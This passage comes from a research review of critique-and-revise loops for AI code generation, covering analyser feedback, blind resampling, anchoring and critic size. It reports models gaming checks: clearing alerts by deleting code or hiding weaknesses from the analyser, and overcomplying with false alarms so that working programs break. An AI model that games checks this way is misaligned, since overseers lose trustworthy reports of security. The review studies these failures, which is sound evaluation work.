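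GPT-5.2 wrote Steering's recommended repair for each Semgrep rule before the experiments, so Steering, like INDICT, combines a tool with a second model's advice. Comment, which passed on only the analyser's message, scored below the model without feedback. Steering and Comment differ in other ways, but the result fits SCGAgent's finding that concrete instructions helped and the names of likely weaknesses did not.

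Even on RiskyPy, of DeepSeek's working programs that were flagged, the judge found only 48% insecure before any feedback. About half were therefore already secure, so an alert could only prompt needless changes to them.

Results also varied by the type of alert. Across the three benchmarks, Lunghi and colleagues found that Steering with DeepSeek made an insecure program secure 21 times and never broke a working one when the alert was about `eval`, a command that runs text as code. For unsafe XML parsers, it made a program secure 30 times and broke one twice. For `shell=True`, the fault in the ping function, it made a program secure four times and broke one five times. Replacing a parser is a simple substitution, whereas turning a shell string into a list of arguments can mean rewriting the code around it. This difference can't fully explain the results, since removing `eval` often takes a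 similar rewrite.

Two other models, both from the Qwen2.5 family, had no significant gain in working and secure programs from any method on any of the three benchmarks. The models often removed the flagged code but couldn't write a working replacement.

An alert that is wrong for the task can lead models to break working code. BaxBench tests each web application in an isolated container, and the task requires the server to listen on the address 0.0.0.0 so that the tests can reach it. Semgrep flags that address as a risk. With Steering, the models removed it in 79 of 83 cases, although the prompt told them to ignore recommendations that conflicted with the task. FDSP with Bandit did more damage, reducing DeepSeek's share of working applications from 65.9% to 2.4%.

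Lunghi and colleagues call this behaviour *overcompliance*. Human developers often ignore false alarms, which leaves their programs intact, but a model that acts on one can break a working program. The models didn't follow every alert. Many RiskyPy tasks require requests to user-supplied web addresses, which Semgrep also flags, and DeepSeek kept the flagged code in 53% of those cases. Lunghi and colleagues recommend filtering out alerts that conflict with the task before they reach the model. They also suggest letting the model dispute an alert if it can justify the flagged code from the task's requirements.

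### When the same analyser guides and grades

If an analyser supplies the feedback and also scores the result, the score largely measures whether the model followed the feedback. Suppose 400 of 1,000 programs are vulnerable, and an analyser flags 200 of them, along with 100 secure programs. The initial pass rate is 70%. A loop that clears every alert raises it to 100%, however many of the flagged vulnerabilities it actually repairs. If it repairs all 200, the 200 vulnerable programs that the analyser missed remain. If it repairs only half and hides the rest from the analyser, 300 vulnerable programs remain.

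A code change can easily hide a weakness without fixing it. In the ping function, the programmer could store the shell setting in a dictionary and pass the dictionary to `subprocess.run`. A rule that searches for the text `shell=True` would no longer match, but the command injection would still work. A model could do this unintentionally. If the loop stops when the alerts are gone, any change that removes them will end the refinement, even if the weakness remains.

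A model can also clear an alert by deleting the code. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Secure Code Generation* (2025) reports a case in which a model, under a technique meant to make its code safer, removed everything except an import and the function's declaration, leaving code that had no vulnerability but did nothing. A functional test would catch this but not a hidden vulnerability.

The two kinds of score differed widely on RiskyPy. When success meant a working program without alerts, Steering raised DeepSeek's score by 47 points, from 10.0% to 57.1%. With the separate security judge, the gain was 12 points. Comment more than doubled the alert-based score, while the judge's score fell by 7 points, which was not statistically significant. FDSP with Semgrep had the highest alert-based score, but the judge rated it below Self-Refine, which uses no analyser.

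Part of the difference comes from false alarms. When a model rewrites a secure program to satisfy the analyser, the alert-based score rises but the program is no more secure. The judge is also a noisy measure, although the loop wasn't optimising for it. Two experts labelled 50 of the programs and agreed with each other on only 66% of them. The judge agreed with one expert on 74% and the other on 72%. When the experts agreed with each other, the judge matched them in 85% of cases.

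This problem affects several published results. Blyth and colleagues report that their loop reduced the rate of security issues in GPT-4o's code from over 40% to 13% within ten rounds, but they used Bandit both to find the faults to repair and to count the ones that remained. They also cite an earlier result in which Bandit's feedback reduced the vulnerability rate of GPT-4's code from 40.2% to 7.4%, a relative fall of 82%. For the same approach, they cite a 30.8% reduction in issues flagged by CodeQL, an analyser that hadn't guided the repairs. If that figure is also relative, the improvement was much smaller when measured with a different tool.

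Using the same tool to guide revisions and judge the results is also a problem outside code. Gou and colleagues used an online service that scores text for toxicity to guide ChatGPT's revisions, decide when to stop and grade the final output. The measured probability of toxic output fell from 19.2% to 4.0% with the service's feedback and rose to 22.3% without it. The feedback may well have reduced toxicity, but this comparison can't distinguish less toxic text from text that merely scores better on that service.

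A second analyser is a partial solution. *Understanding and Improving Model Editing for Secure Code Generation* (2026), which scores code with CodeQL, adds a benchmark that also uses SonarQube and a manual check of 40 programs. These additions make its conclusions less likely to depend on one tool's errors. But analysers often have similar rules. Semgrep and Bandit both flag `eval`, `shell=True` and unsafe XML parsers, and on RiskyPy their alert rates rose and fell together. When Semgrep guided DeepSeek through Steering, the share of programs flagged by Bandit fell from 90% to 31%, although Bandit took no part. Security tests and live attacks provide a more independent check because they don't depend on the same rules.

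INDICT avoided this circularity when measuring code security, but not in the scores assigned by GPT-3.5, which also advised the critics. Some of the small gains from adding tools could therefore come from GPT-3.5 giving higher scores to code and answers that follow its own advice.

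## Whether the gain comes from the critique or from another attempt

A critique-and-revise loop gives the actor both advice and another attempt. Language models pick their tokens partly at random, so a model that fails a task once may solve it on the next try without advice. Anyone who compares a loop with a single draft therefore credits the critique with successes that the extra attempts alone would have produced.

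### What another attempt is worth

If a model solves a task with probability p on each independent attempt, its chance of solving it at least once in n attempts is:

```
P(solved within n attempts) = 1 − (1 − p)^n
```

If each independent attempt has a 30% chance of success, three attempts raise the chance of at least one success to 66%. This calculation assumes there is a way to identify the successful attempt, usually a set of unit tests.

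The right control for a refinement loop is *blind resampling*, in which the experimenter sends the model the original prompt again, without the failed program or any comment on it, and allows the same budget as the loop. The budget can be counted in programs, model calls or tokens. The choice matters because a critic uses calls and tokens without writing a program.

In *Is Self-Repair a Silver Bullet for Code Generation?*, Olausson, Inala and colleagues (2023) made an early comparison between repairing code and drawing fresh samples. They counted each draft and each repair as one sample. On 300 APPS problems, when GPT-4 wrote ten drafts and repaired each failed draft once, its pass rate was 1.05 times that of 20 fresh samples. When it wrote only two drafts and repaired each up to ten times, its pass rate was 0.97 times that of 22 fresh samples. Repair worked better with more drafts, probably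 because at least one was then likely to be nearly correct. This count leaves out the tokens used for written explanations, but the overall trends were the same when Olausson and colleagues counted tokens instead of samples.

"Is Self-Repair a Silver Bullet for Code Generation?" tested whether a better critique helps when the number of attempts stays the same. It took 40 incorrect GPT-4 programs and collected two critiques of each from human programmers and two from GPT-4. GPT-4 then wrote 25 repairs for every critique. The repairs passed the tests 33.3% of the time with GPT-4's critiques and 52.6% with the human ones. Since the failed programs were the same, the difference must come from the critiques. On a quick reading, 32 of GPT-4's 80 critiques were plainly inaccurate, compared with 7 of the 80 human ones. So a good critique can help more than another attempt, but a model's critique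 of its own code is often poor.

### Retrying with and without the failed program

Verma (2026), in *Try Again, Don't Look Back*, separated the parts of a typical repair prompt. The experiment used Qwen2.5-Coder, a family of open code models, with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters. The tasks were the 378 short Python problems in MBPP+, a version of MBPP with many more tests. Each model wrote one draft per task and then had up to eight retries on the tasks it had failed, under four conditions:

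- **Blind resampling:** the original task and nothing else.
- **Placebo:** the task, the failed program and a notice that the program is incorrect.
- **Test output:** the task, the failed program and the failing input, with the expected and actual results.
- **Reflection:** the same as test output, plus an instruction to explain the failure in words before rewriting the program.

Reflection comes closest to a critique-and-revise loop, with one model as both actor and critic. All four conditions started from the same drafts, and a task ended as soon as a program passed. The table gives the percentage of tasks solved and the number of output tokens used.

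| Condition | 1.5B | 3B | 7B | Tokens, 1.5B | Tokens, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First draft only | 56.6 | 59.8 | 70.9 | – | – |
| Blind resampling | 74.9 | 77.8 | 82.0 | 63,000 | 49,000 |
| Placebo | 68.8 | 70.9 | 80.2 | 90,000 | 59,000 |
| Test output | 68.8 | 73.5 | 81.0 | 129,000 | 55,000 |
| Reflection | 68.8 | 74.3 | 82.8 | 345,000 | 122,000 |

With the 1.5B model, retries with test output raise the score by 12.2 points over the first draft, but blind resampling raises it by 18.3. Of the 164 tasks that the first drafts left unsolved, the model solved 46 with test output and 69 without it. Test output therefore appears to help when the baseline is the first draft, but not when it is blind resampling, which scores 6.1 points higher.

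The loss came from including the failed program in the prompt. In the placebo condition, which added only that program and a bare notice of failure, the score fell by 6.1 points at 1.5B and 6.9 at 3B, and both drops were statistically significant. Adding the test output to that prompt changed the score by 0.0, 2.6 and 0.8 points across the three sizes, and none of these changes was significant.

At 7B parameters, there were no statistically significant differences among the four conditions. Reflection solved three more tasks than blind resampling but used two and a half times as many tokens. At every model size, about half of the total gain came in the first two retries.

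The test output came from the same tests that scored the programs. Any leak of the answers would have favoured the conditions with test output, so it can't explain why they did worse than resampling at the smaller sizes. The experiment left out longer programs and used only one wording of the reflection prompt.

### Anchoring

Verma's explanation is *anchoring*, the tendency of a model shown its own failed program to reproduce it with small edits. For instance, a model shown the first draft of the ping function might add quotation marks around the host name and keep `shell=True`, whereas it might write an argument list if it started afresh.

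Verma measured anchoring by comparing the text of consecutive attempts on a similarity scale where 1 means identical. Putting the failed program in the prompt raised the average similarity by 0.30 to 0.38. Between 33% and 68% of retries were then near-copies of the previous attempt (similarity above 0.95), compared with 2% to 14% under blind resampling. Reflection reduced the number of near-copies by about a third.

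Less copying didn't always come with a higher score. At 1.5B, reflection lowered the similarity by 0.11 compared with test output, yet the two conditions had the same score. Anchoring is still a plausible cause of the gap between resampling and the other conditions, but it doesn't explain the differences among those other conditions well.

Verma tested whether small models do worse with any long prompt by adding two correct solutions that the model had written for other tasks, and found no significant change at any size. This suggests that the problem is the model's own failed code. However, the evidence is indirect. The scores without added solutions match those of the first drafts, so the test seems to cover a single attempt instead of eight retries.

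Verma also ruled out two technical causes. The main experiment used *quantised* models, which store their weights at low precision, but at full precision the 1.5B model's loss from test output was almost the same, at 6.3 points. The effect also appeared in DeepSeek-Coder, a model family from another company. There the placebo scored 13.8 points below resampling at 1.3B and 4.5 points below at 6.7B, and test output again had no significant effect beyond the placebo's.

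Across the six configurations, the placebo's loss was larger for models with weaker first drafts, with a correlation of 0.96. Verma concludes that anchoring does more harm when the first attempt is worse. But the pattern arises partly because models retry only the tasks they have failed, and weaker models fail more of them. As a share of failed tasks, the loss was 17% for DeepSeek-Coder 1.3B and 11% for the 6.7B version, and 14%, 17% and 7% for the three quantised Qwen models. The loss still shrinks for the strongest models, but much less steeply than the correlation suggests.

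### Test results on harder tasks

İşcan (2026), in *Falsification, Not Exposure*, ran a similar experiment on tasks that are much harder for the models. It used three models with 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters on MBPP+ and HumanEval+, an extended version of HumanEval. İşcan kept only the task-model pairs for which none of eight earlier programs had passed the basic tests. This left 512 pairs, and İşcan tested 290 of them, with at most 60 per model on each benchmark.

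Each condition allowed four new programs per combination. Success required at least one of them to pass both the basic tests and a larger set that never appeared in a prompt. Some prompts included *executed facts*, up to six of the tests that the program had failed, written out as inputs and outputs. A placebo replaced these with the same number of general reminders about requirements.

| Added to the task | Solved, out of 290 |
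|---|---|
| Nothing (blind resampling) | 26 |
| Failed program and executed facts | 26 |
| Instruction to write a corrected, different solution | 23 |
| Executed facts only | 15 |
| Failed program and general reminders | 11 |
| Failed program only | 8 |

Every prompt with a failed program also included the instruction to write a corrected, different solution. İşcan tested the instruction alone in a follow-up to check whether this wording caused the poor results with bare code. The instruction-only prompt solved nearly as many combinations as blind resampling, so the failed program or the longer prompt must account for most of the loss. Length alone is an unlikely cause, because the prompt with executed facts was slightly longer than the one with general reminders and solved more than twice as many combinations.

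Executed facts therefore made failed code much more useful. The prompt with both solved 21 combinations that the prompt with only the code didn't, and failed on three that the code-only prompt solved. Compared with the placebo, it solved 22 that the placebo didn't and failed on seven that the placebo solved. Both differences are statistically significant, but the facts only brought the model back to the level of blind resampling.

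The two conditions tied, but the model solved mostly different tasks under each. It solved only six combinations under both conditions, and 20 under each that it didn't solve under the other. Success was rare and partly random, so two separate runs of blind resampling might also have had little overlap. The small overlap is therefore weak evidence that a developer would solve more by splitting the budget between the two methods.

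The benefit of executed facts also varied between samples. In a sample of 60 combinations drawn from those left out of the main one, the prompt with facts solved two fewer than the placebo. İşcan later ran 69 combinations in which the best earlier program already passed at least a third of the basic tests, since a near miss should be easiest to repair. There, the prompt with facts solved only one more than the placebo and six more than blind resampling, and even the difference of six could be due to chance (p = 0.07).

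### Where the two experiments disagree

Verma and İşcan both found that small models did worse when shown their failed code than when they started afresh, and neither found a form of feedback that clearly beat blind resampling. Their results differ on test output. In Verma's experiment, it gave no measurable benefit over a notice that the code had failed. In İşcan's main sample, models given test output solved more than three times as many combinations as those given only the code.

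Verma's and İşcan's results still conflict in the setting they share, Qwen2.5-Coder 1.5B on MBPP+. Verma's scores with and without test output were identical. Of İşcan's 47 combinations in this setting, the model solved six with executed facts, two with the placebo and one with bare code. These numbers are too small to resolve the conflict.

The choice of tasks may explain some of the difference. Verma retried every task that the model had failed once, including many that it could solve by chance on another attempt. İşcan kept only tasks that the model had failed eight times, where another random attempt is less likely to succeed and information about the fault may matter more. This selection puts blind resampling at a disadvantage, which makes its tie with executed facts more impressive.

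The prompts also differed. İşcan gave the model up to six failed tests and asked for a different solution, which may have weakened the anchoring. A simpler explanation, based on the later samples, is that the main result overstated the benefit. Overall, the evidence is consistent with test output having a small positive effect or none in models of this size.

### What this means for INDICT

Le and colleagues included a control for repeated attempts. They ran CommandR and CodeLlama 13B through several rounds without critics or tools, each time adding the model's earlier outputs to the prompt and asking for a better one. The scores rose only marginally, much less than with INDICT.

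This control puts the model's earlier code in its prompt, which is the condition that did worst in both experiments with small models. Anchoring may have lowered the control's score and made the critics look more useful than they were. The effect could be small, since Verma found no significant loss at 7B and both of INDICT's models were larger. INDICT's actor also revises with its previous draft in the prompt, so anchoring could lower its score too.

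The main text of the INDICT paper does not report a test of blind resampling with an equal budget. Le and colleagues limited INDICT and the other loops they tested to three rounds of revision, but INDICT makes more calls per round than a loop with one critic, and none of the other systems was plain resampling. A fair comparison could give the base model at least six fresh attempts, one for each program in a full INDICT run, or at least 21, one for each model call.

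However, luck alone can't explain INDICT's gains. In Verma's and İşcan's experiments, a task counted as solved if any attempt passed. According to its equations, INDICT carries forward the latest revision without selecting the safest version. If the actor ignored the critiques and wrote a fresh program each time, the last program would on average be no more secure than the first. So the revisions must have been better by the measures Le and colleagues used.

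It is less clear whether the critics' comments caused the improvement. Any second prompt that mentions security might lead the actor to add a check or refuse a malicious request. A placebo critique, such as a fixed note that the program may contain a weakness, could test this. The closest test is the INDICT variant with a fixed search question, which achieved more than half of the full system's safety gain. It isn't a true placebo, because the actor still received the search results.

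### Choosing a winner without a test

Blind resampling without a critic still requires a way to choose among the programs, and both experiments used tests. Olausson and colleagues note that real software projects are unlikely to have tests for every piece of code. The problem is worse for security. Both versions of the ping function correctly report whether a machine answers, so the one with the injection flaw would pass an ordinary test. A developer who had already written a test for command injection would be unlikely to need a critic to point out the flaw.

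A static analyser can serve as a substitute, but an unreliable one limits what resampling can achieve. In Firouzi and Ghafari's sample, 61% of the programs were secure. If every draft had that chance of being secure, a perfect test would find a secure one among three drafts 94% of the time. Semgrep's error rates in the same sample imply that about 70% of the programs it passes are secure. A system that resampled until Semgrep raised no alert would therefore return secure code about 70% of the time, however many drafts it wrote. The result would be worse if the model tended to repeat the same undetected weakness.

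A similar problem arises with malicious requests. CommandR gave a harmless answer to about one in five cyberattack requests, so several fresh attempts would often include a refusal. But the system would have to identify the refusal as the right answer, and INDICT assigns that judgement to its safety critic. A critic could make that choice without writing any advice. Comparing a critic that picks among fresh drafts with one that guides revisions would show whether the advice helps beyond the critic's ability to spot a bad answer.

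Kadam's 2026 review provides the broadest evidence on resampling with an imperfect selector. Few of its 628 studies gave the methods they compared equal computation. Kadam then compared techniques at equal budgets of four, eight or sixteen model calls. The baseline was *best-of-n* sampling, in which the model writes n programs and a ranking formula picks one. The formula relied heavily on analyser alerts.

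Best-of-n matched or beat self-refinement, a reviewer agent and three other approaches in 13 to 16 of every 16 comparisons. The comparisons used measures that the ranking formula didn't optimise, including CWEval and BaxBench. So even an imperfect selector made resampling competitive with critics on security as well as correctness. Feedback from an analyser led to fewer alerts than best-of-n, but a judge model rated the resulting code lower for every model tested.

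In Kadam's comparison of 66 published techniques on Gemma 4 31B, 51 scored higher than a single draft on the quality they were designed to improve. Only one beat best-of-n by more than the margin of error, which is about what chance would produce in 66 comparisons, and 22 scored below best-of-n. Gemma 4 31B is much larger than the models in Verma's and İşcan's experiments, so comparing methods at an equal budget matters for more than just very small models.

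On both Gemma models in the equal-budget comparison, the programs that best-of-n chose passed fewer hidden correctness tests as the number of samples grew. This is probably because a larger pool is more likely to contain a program that raises few alerts but doesn't work, which the ranking formula may then select.

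## How results vary with model size

Verma's and İşcan's models had at most 7 billion parameters, the numerical values that training adjusts. Verma found that showing a model its failed program did less harm to the strongest models. A model's size, measured in parameters, could also affect how much a critic helps. Le and colleagues tested INDICT's critics on CodeLlama with 7, 13 and 34 billion parameters (7B, 13B and 34B).

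### The critics at three sizes of CodeLlama

The table compares each model's results, in percent, without critics and with both critics. Neither version uses tools. Helpfulness without critics is again 50% by definition.

| Model | Safety, no critics | Safety, critics | Change | Unsafe outputs removed | Helpfulness, critics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama 7B | 56.3 | 64.9 | +8.6 | 20 | 61.4 |
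| CodeLlama 13B | 59.1 | 78.0 | +18.9 | 46 | 59.0 |
| CodeLlama 34B | 56.7 | 68.8 | +12.1 | 28 | 63.4 |

Safety and helpfulness both improved at every model size, by at least three standard errors. But neither gain grew steadily with size. The 13B model improved the most in safety and the least in helpfulness.

The 13B model's safety gain is about three standard errors larger than the 7B model's, so that difference is probably real. Its lead over the 34B model is only about two standard errors. The three helpfulness scores are so close that the differences may be noise. These scores also have different baselines, since the 34B model is compared with a 34B model's first answer.

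With only three sizes, one unusual model can create or hide a trend. The critics raised CommandR's safety score by 22.8 points, nearly twice the gain for the largest CodeLlama. CommandR has 35 billion parameters, almost the same as that CodeLlama, so something other than size must explain the difference.

### Llama 3 with the full loop

Le and colleagues also ran two sizes of Llama 3, Meta's general-purpose model family, but only with the full loop, including tools. The scores are again in percent.

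| Measure | Model | Alone | With INDICT | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secure code, CVS | 8B | 81.8 | 92.6 | +10.8 |
| Secure code, CVS | 70B | 85.2 | 94.8 | +9.6 |
| Helpfulness win rate, CVS | 8B | 47.4 | 62.4 | +15.0 |
| Helpfulness win rate, CVS | 70B | 51.0 | 65.8 | +14.8 |
| Benign answers, HarmBench | 8B | 68.4 | 82.4 | +14.0 |
| Benign answers, HarmBench | 70B | 67.8 | 79.5 | +11.7 |

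The smaller model gained slightly more from the loop on all three measures than the larger model, which has almost nine times as many parameters, but chance could explain each difference.

The security comparison depends heavily on C++, where the share of programs that passed the detector rose from 43% to 91% for the 8B model and from 63% to 98% for the 70B model. These increases account for 9.6 points of the smaller model's 10.8-point overall gain and 7.0 points of the larger model's 9.6-point gain. In Java and PHP, both models' pass rates fell by between one and eight points, but the detector barely separates secure from insecure code in those languages.

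The 8B model with the loop also scored higher on all three measures than the 70B model without it, but it doesn't necessarily use less computation. Computation per token is roughly proportional to model size, so one call to the 70B model takes about as much computation as nine calls of the same length to the 8B model. A full INDICT run takes at least 21 calls, although many of them produce only a short critique.

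### Larger models are not safer to begin with

Before any review, larger models often did worse on INDICT's safety tests. The table shows the Llama 2 chat models' scores, which Le and colleagues took from Bhatt and colleagues. The first two columns give the percentage of programs that passed the detector, and the last gives the percentage of harmless answers to requests for help with cyberattacks.

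| Llama 2 chat | Autocomplete | Instruct | Cyberattack requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 88.1 | 69.9 | 61.4 |
| 13B | 82.1 | 68.9 | 55.8 |
| 30B | 79.2 | 64.2 | 27.5 |
| 70B | 76.2 | 64.4 | 69.0 |

On Autocomplete, the score falls at every step, and the total drop of 11.9 points is almost ten standard errors. CodeLlama's score also falls, but by less, from 75.8% at 13B to 72.8% at 34B.

A small model may avoid the detector's flags by writing less code or by leaving out the database query the task needs, so these falls don't prove that larger models write more dangerous software.

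Attack requests present a similar problem, because a model that lacks the skill to help an attacker can score well. The scores also depend on how Meta trained each model to refuse, which may be why the 30B model scores so far below both the next smaller and the next larger model.

In the other attack tests, the larger Llama 3 and CodeLlama models were less safe when asked to misuse a code interpreter but safer when an attacker planted harmful rules in the prompt. From 8B to 70B, Llama 3's rate of harmless answers fell from 71.4% to 61.0% on interpreter misuse, while its score on planted rules rose from 51.9% to 68.0%. From 13B to 70B, CodeLlama fell from 86.6% to 76.4% on interpreter misuse and rose from 63.1% to 82.8% on planted rules.

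### Changing one role at a time

INDICT's results can't show whether a larger critic gives better advice, because the actor and both critics are always the same model, so moving from 7B to 34B changes all three at once. A larger critic may find more faults, but a larger actor may leave fewer or subtler ones to find. These effects could partly cancel out, which would produce an irregular series like CodeLlama's.

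Olausson and colleagues had already separated the roles in 2023, with a weaker model as the actor and a stronger one explaining why each failed program was wrong. On HumanEval, GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 explained CodeLlama 13B's failures. On the harder APPS problems, GPT-3.5 explained CodeLlama's failures, and GPT-4 explained GPT-3.5's.

In every pairing, the weaker model solved more problems with the stronger model's explanations than with its own. It also solved more than it did by sampling the same number of programs from scratch. On HumanEval, GPT-4's explanations helped CodeLlama more than GPT-3.5's did. On APPS, the weaker models using their own explanations had mostly done no better than fresh sampling, so poor diagnosis was a large part of what limited them.

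GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 differ from CodeLlama in training as well as size, so these pairings test the critic's overall ability. A more recent paper, *Asymmetric Capacity Allocation in Self-Refinement Pipelines* (Yang, Harris and colleagues, 2026), isolates size better by using two families of open models, Qwen3 from 0.6B to 32B and Gemma 3 from 1B to 27B. It splits the loop into a generator that writes the draft, a critic that reviews it and a refiner that revises it. INDICT's actor fills both the generator and refiner roles.

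Yang and colleagues varied the size of the model in one role at a time and kept the models in the other two roles at the largest size. Only one of their five benchmarks, PIE, involves code. The task is to make a slow program faster without changing what it does, and the score is the percentage of programs that are both correct and faster. The table shows the gap in percentage points between the best and worst scores across model sizes for each role.

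| Role that changed size | Qwen3 | Gemma 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Generator | 28.0 | 37.5 |
| Critic | 4.0 | 5.0 |
| Refiner | 50.0 | 17.0 |

The critic's size mattered less than the generator's or the refiner's on all five benchmarks, including PIE, but having a critic still helped. With the 0.6B Qwen model as critic, the PIE score was 9.0 points higher than without a critique when averaged over generator sizes, and 11.1 points higher when averaged over refiner sizes. A refiner that was too small could leave the result worse than the first draft.

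Yang and colleagues consider two reasons why a larger critic adds so little. Its critiques may be only slightly better, or the refiner may not make full use of them. In one of their examples, from a meeting-planning benchmark, a draft schedule has two faults. The 0.6B critic detects that one meeting is too short, and the 32B critic also detects that another falls outside the person's available hours.

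Differences in the tasks and actors may explain why these results seem to conflict with Olausson and colleagues' finding that a stronger critic helped a great deal. Every PIE task starts from a program that needs to be faster, so even general advice about efficiency is relevant, whereas a wrong answer to an APPS problem needs a specific diagnosis. Yang and colleagues also kept the same 32B refiner while they varied the Qwen critic, and such a model may spot many faults without help, which CodeLlama 13B was less able to do.

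A safety critic's job is probably more like diagnosing a wrong answer. Repairing the ping function required knowing what `shell=True` does, in addition to good general advice like "check your inputs". Neither experiment measured security, so the effect of a safety critic's size is untested.

### When the critic is weaker than the actor

*One Step Forward, Two Steps Back*, an ICLR 2026 paper, tested whether Self-Refine could save compute by using a small critic with a larger actor, the model that writes the code. On LiveCodeBench's programming-contest problems, the loop did not reliably raise the share of solved problems and often lowered it. Critics reported faults that didn't exist in working programs, and the actor introduced real bugs while trying to fix them. This happened even when the actor and critic were the same size, and smaller critics made it worse.

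The smaller critics also raised the total cost, because their objections led to more rounds of revision. Suppose a revision by the large model costs 10 units, a critique by the same model costs 5, and a critique by a small model costs 0.5. One round then costs 15 units with the large critic and 10.5 with the small one. If the small critic's false alarms cause a second round, the total rises to 21, because the large model has to rewrite the program again.

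This problem may not show up on PIE because the critic there never has to recognise a program that should stay as it is. On LiveCodeBench, many drafts are already correct, and the critic should suggest no changes to them.

*Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured how often reviewers repair and break code. The study used two commercial systems, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.5, on 116 medium and hard LiveCodeBench tasks. One model wrote a program, and either the same model or the other one reviewed it once without running it. The reviewer then returned a final program, so it acted as both critic and reviser.

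| Writer | Reviewer | Passed before review (%) | Passed after review (%) | Failed programs fixed | Working programs broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | Claude | 71.6 | 89.7 | 26 of 33 | 5 of 83 |
| Codex | Codex | 71.6 | 84.5 | 21 of 33 | 6 of 83 |
| Claude | Claude | 91.4 | 91.4 | 3 of 10 | 3 of 106 |
| Claude | Codex | 91.4 | 82.8 | 3 of 10 | 13 of 106 |

Both reviewers significantly improved Codex's programs. Claude's review of its own work changed nothing overall, and Codex's review of Claude's work made it significantly worse.

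The final pass rate depended mainly on which model wrote the last version. It was about 90% when Claude did and about 84% when Codex did, regardless of which model wrote the draft. The refiner was also important in the Qwen3 results. The design allowed Claude either to review Codex's program or to solve the problem again, so it is unclear which it did.

On these tasks, Claude alone passed 91.4% at $0.23 per task, while Codex followed by Claude passed 89.7% at $0.44. If a stronger model is affordable as a reviewer, it is therefore worth testing as the writer too.

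Some of the benefit to Codex had little to do with programming. In one case Xiang and colleagues inspected, Claude only removed formatting marks that had kept the test system from reading the program. They also saw Codex replace a working solution with a different algorithm that failed, whereas Claude tended to make local repairs. They didn't count how often each happened. Their prompt may have encouraged rewriting, because it required the reviewer to return a complete program even when the draft needed no change.

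### How accurate a reviewer has to be

Simple arithmetic explains why the same reviewer can help one writer and harm another. Let p be the share of drafts that work, f the share of failed drafts that the reviewer fixes and b the share of working drafts that it breaks. The share that works after the review is:

```
p' = p × (1 − b) + (1 − p) × f
```

The review improves the result only if:

```
f / b  >  p / (1 − p)
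```

The better the writer, the more careful the reviewer must be. For Codex's drafts, the right-hand side is 2.5, so a reviewer has to be at least 2.5 times as likely to fix a failed program as to break a working one. As reviewers of these drafts, Claude had a ratio of about 13 and Codex about 9, so both helped. For Claude's drafts, the right-hand side is 10.6. Claude's ratio only just matched it, and Codex's ratio of 2.4 fell far short.

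A reviewer's ratio varies with whose drafts it reviews. Codex's ratio was about 9 on its own drafts and 2.4 on Claude's, perhaps because the few faults in Claude's drafts are harder to find. Both ratios for Claude's drafts are rough estimates, since only ten of Claude's programs failed.

The same calculation helps explain why INDICT could work with weak critics in 2024. If we substitute safety scores for the share of working programs, CodeLlama started at 56% to 59%, which gives a threshold below 1.5. The critics could make many bad suggestions and still raise the score overall. On CWEval, GPT-4o started with 80.7% working code, which gives a threshold of about 4, and Yu and colleagues found that INDICT reduced that share.

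The stronger the actor, the better a helpfulness critic has to be to improve its code on ordinary programming tasks. Security still leaves more room for improvement, given the low joint scores in Wu and colleagues' tests. But a safety critic can damage a program's function as well as its security, so it has to be good enough at judging both.

### What size stands in for

Model size affects iterative refinement only through the model's abilities, and refinement requires several, including finding the fault in the code. Olausson and colleagues compared GPT-4 with human programmers at explaining faults, and the results depended heavily on problem difficulty. On introductory problems, GPT-4's repairs succeeded 42.6% of the time with its own explanations and 62.2% with human ones. On competition problems, the rates were 3.7% and 14.7%, so human explanations made success about four times as likely.

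The human programmers also expressed doubt in 7 of their 80 explanations, while GPT-4 never did. An actor given a confident but wrong diagnosis has no warning to ignore it.

Le and colleagues acknowledge that a critic also has to follow its role. CommandR is tuned for tool use and conversation, so it may do this better than CodeLlama 34B, which is specialised for code. That would help to explain CommandR's larger gain. The experiment can't confirm this, because CommandR was also the actor and may have made better use of the critic's advice.

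Of the skills involved in refinement, acting on feedback is the most clearly linked to model size. Arimbur (2026), in *How Many Tries Does It Take?*, tested this skill without a critic. Seven models wrote solutions to HumanEval's 164 problems and had up to four attempts to repair each failed solution using only the error message. For four of the models, Arimbur also generated five fresh solutions per problem. All scores in the table are percentages.

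| Model | First attempt | After repairs | Failures repaired | Solved with five fresh samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 67.1 | 76.8 | 29.6 | 79.9 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 75.6 | 89.6 | 57.5 | 86.0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 82.9 | 93.3 | 60.7 | 90.9 |
| Qwen3 32B | 87.8 | 92.7 | 40.0 | 92.7 |

The 70B Llama repaired twice as large a share of its failures as the 8B model (about 71% versus 36% on MBPP), even though a stronger model's failures are probably harder on average. Fresh samples worked slightly better than repair for the 8B model and slightly worse for the 70B model, but the differences were only four or five problems. The two methods also used different sampling settings, so the comparison doesn't isolate the value of the error message.

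Larger models did not always repair a larger share of their failures. Qwen3 32B repaired a smaller share than Scout, which uses only 17 billion of its parameters at a time. Gemini 2.5 Flash, which Google designed for speed and low cost, repaired 72.7%, while the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro repaired 63.6%.

Asking for step-by-step reasoning before the repair also seemed to help the larger models more. Compared with a minimal prompt, it added 1.8 points to the 8B model's gain and 5.5 to the 70B model's. However, the 70B model's first-attempt score varied by three points between runs with the same initial prompt, so some of its 5.5 points may be noise.

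Training can provide these skills without a larger model. *Unlocking LLM Code Correction with Iterative Feedback Loops* (2026) reports that DeepSeek-R1 and o4-mini, both trained to reason at length, kept improving as they revised their code, while models without that training soon stopped improving. Developers can also train a model specifically as a critic. *Teaching Language Models to Critique via Reinforcement Learning* reports that such critics helped even generators stronger than the one used in their training.

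Separating these skills in INDICT would require pairing several sizes of actor with several sizes of each critic and measuring both function and security. There seems to be no such experiment, and no published repeat of the two-critic ablation on code models from 2025 or 2026. Yu and colleagues ran INDICT on two recent models, GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 5, but compared only the complete loop with no loop. It is therefore unknown whether a current model still benefits from two critics instead of one.

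## What happens over repeated rounds

Each successful round leaves fewer errors to fix and more working code to break, so a loop that helps at first can later do harm. INDICT stops after at most five rounds, but other experiments have run for ten or even a hundred.

### The arithmetic of one revision

With p, f and b as before (the shares of programs that work, of failures fixed and of working programs broken), one revision changes the share of working programs by:

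```
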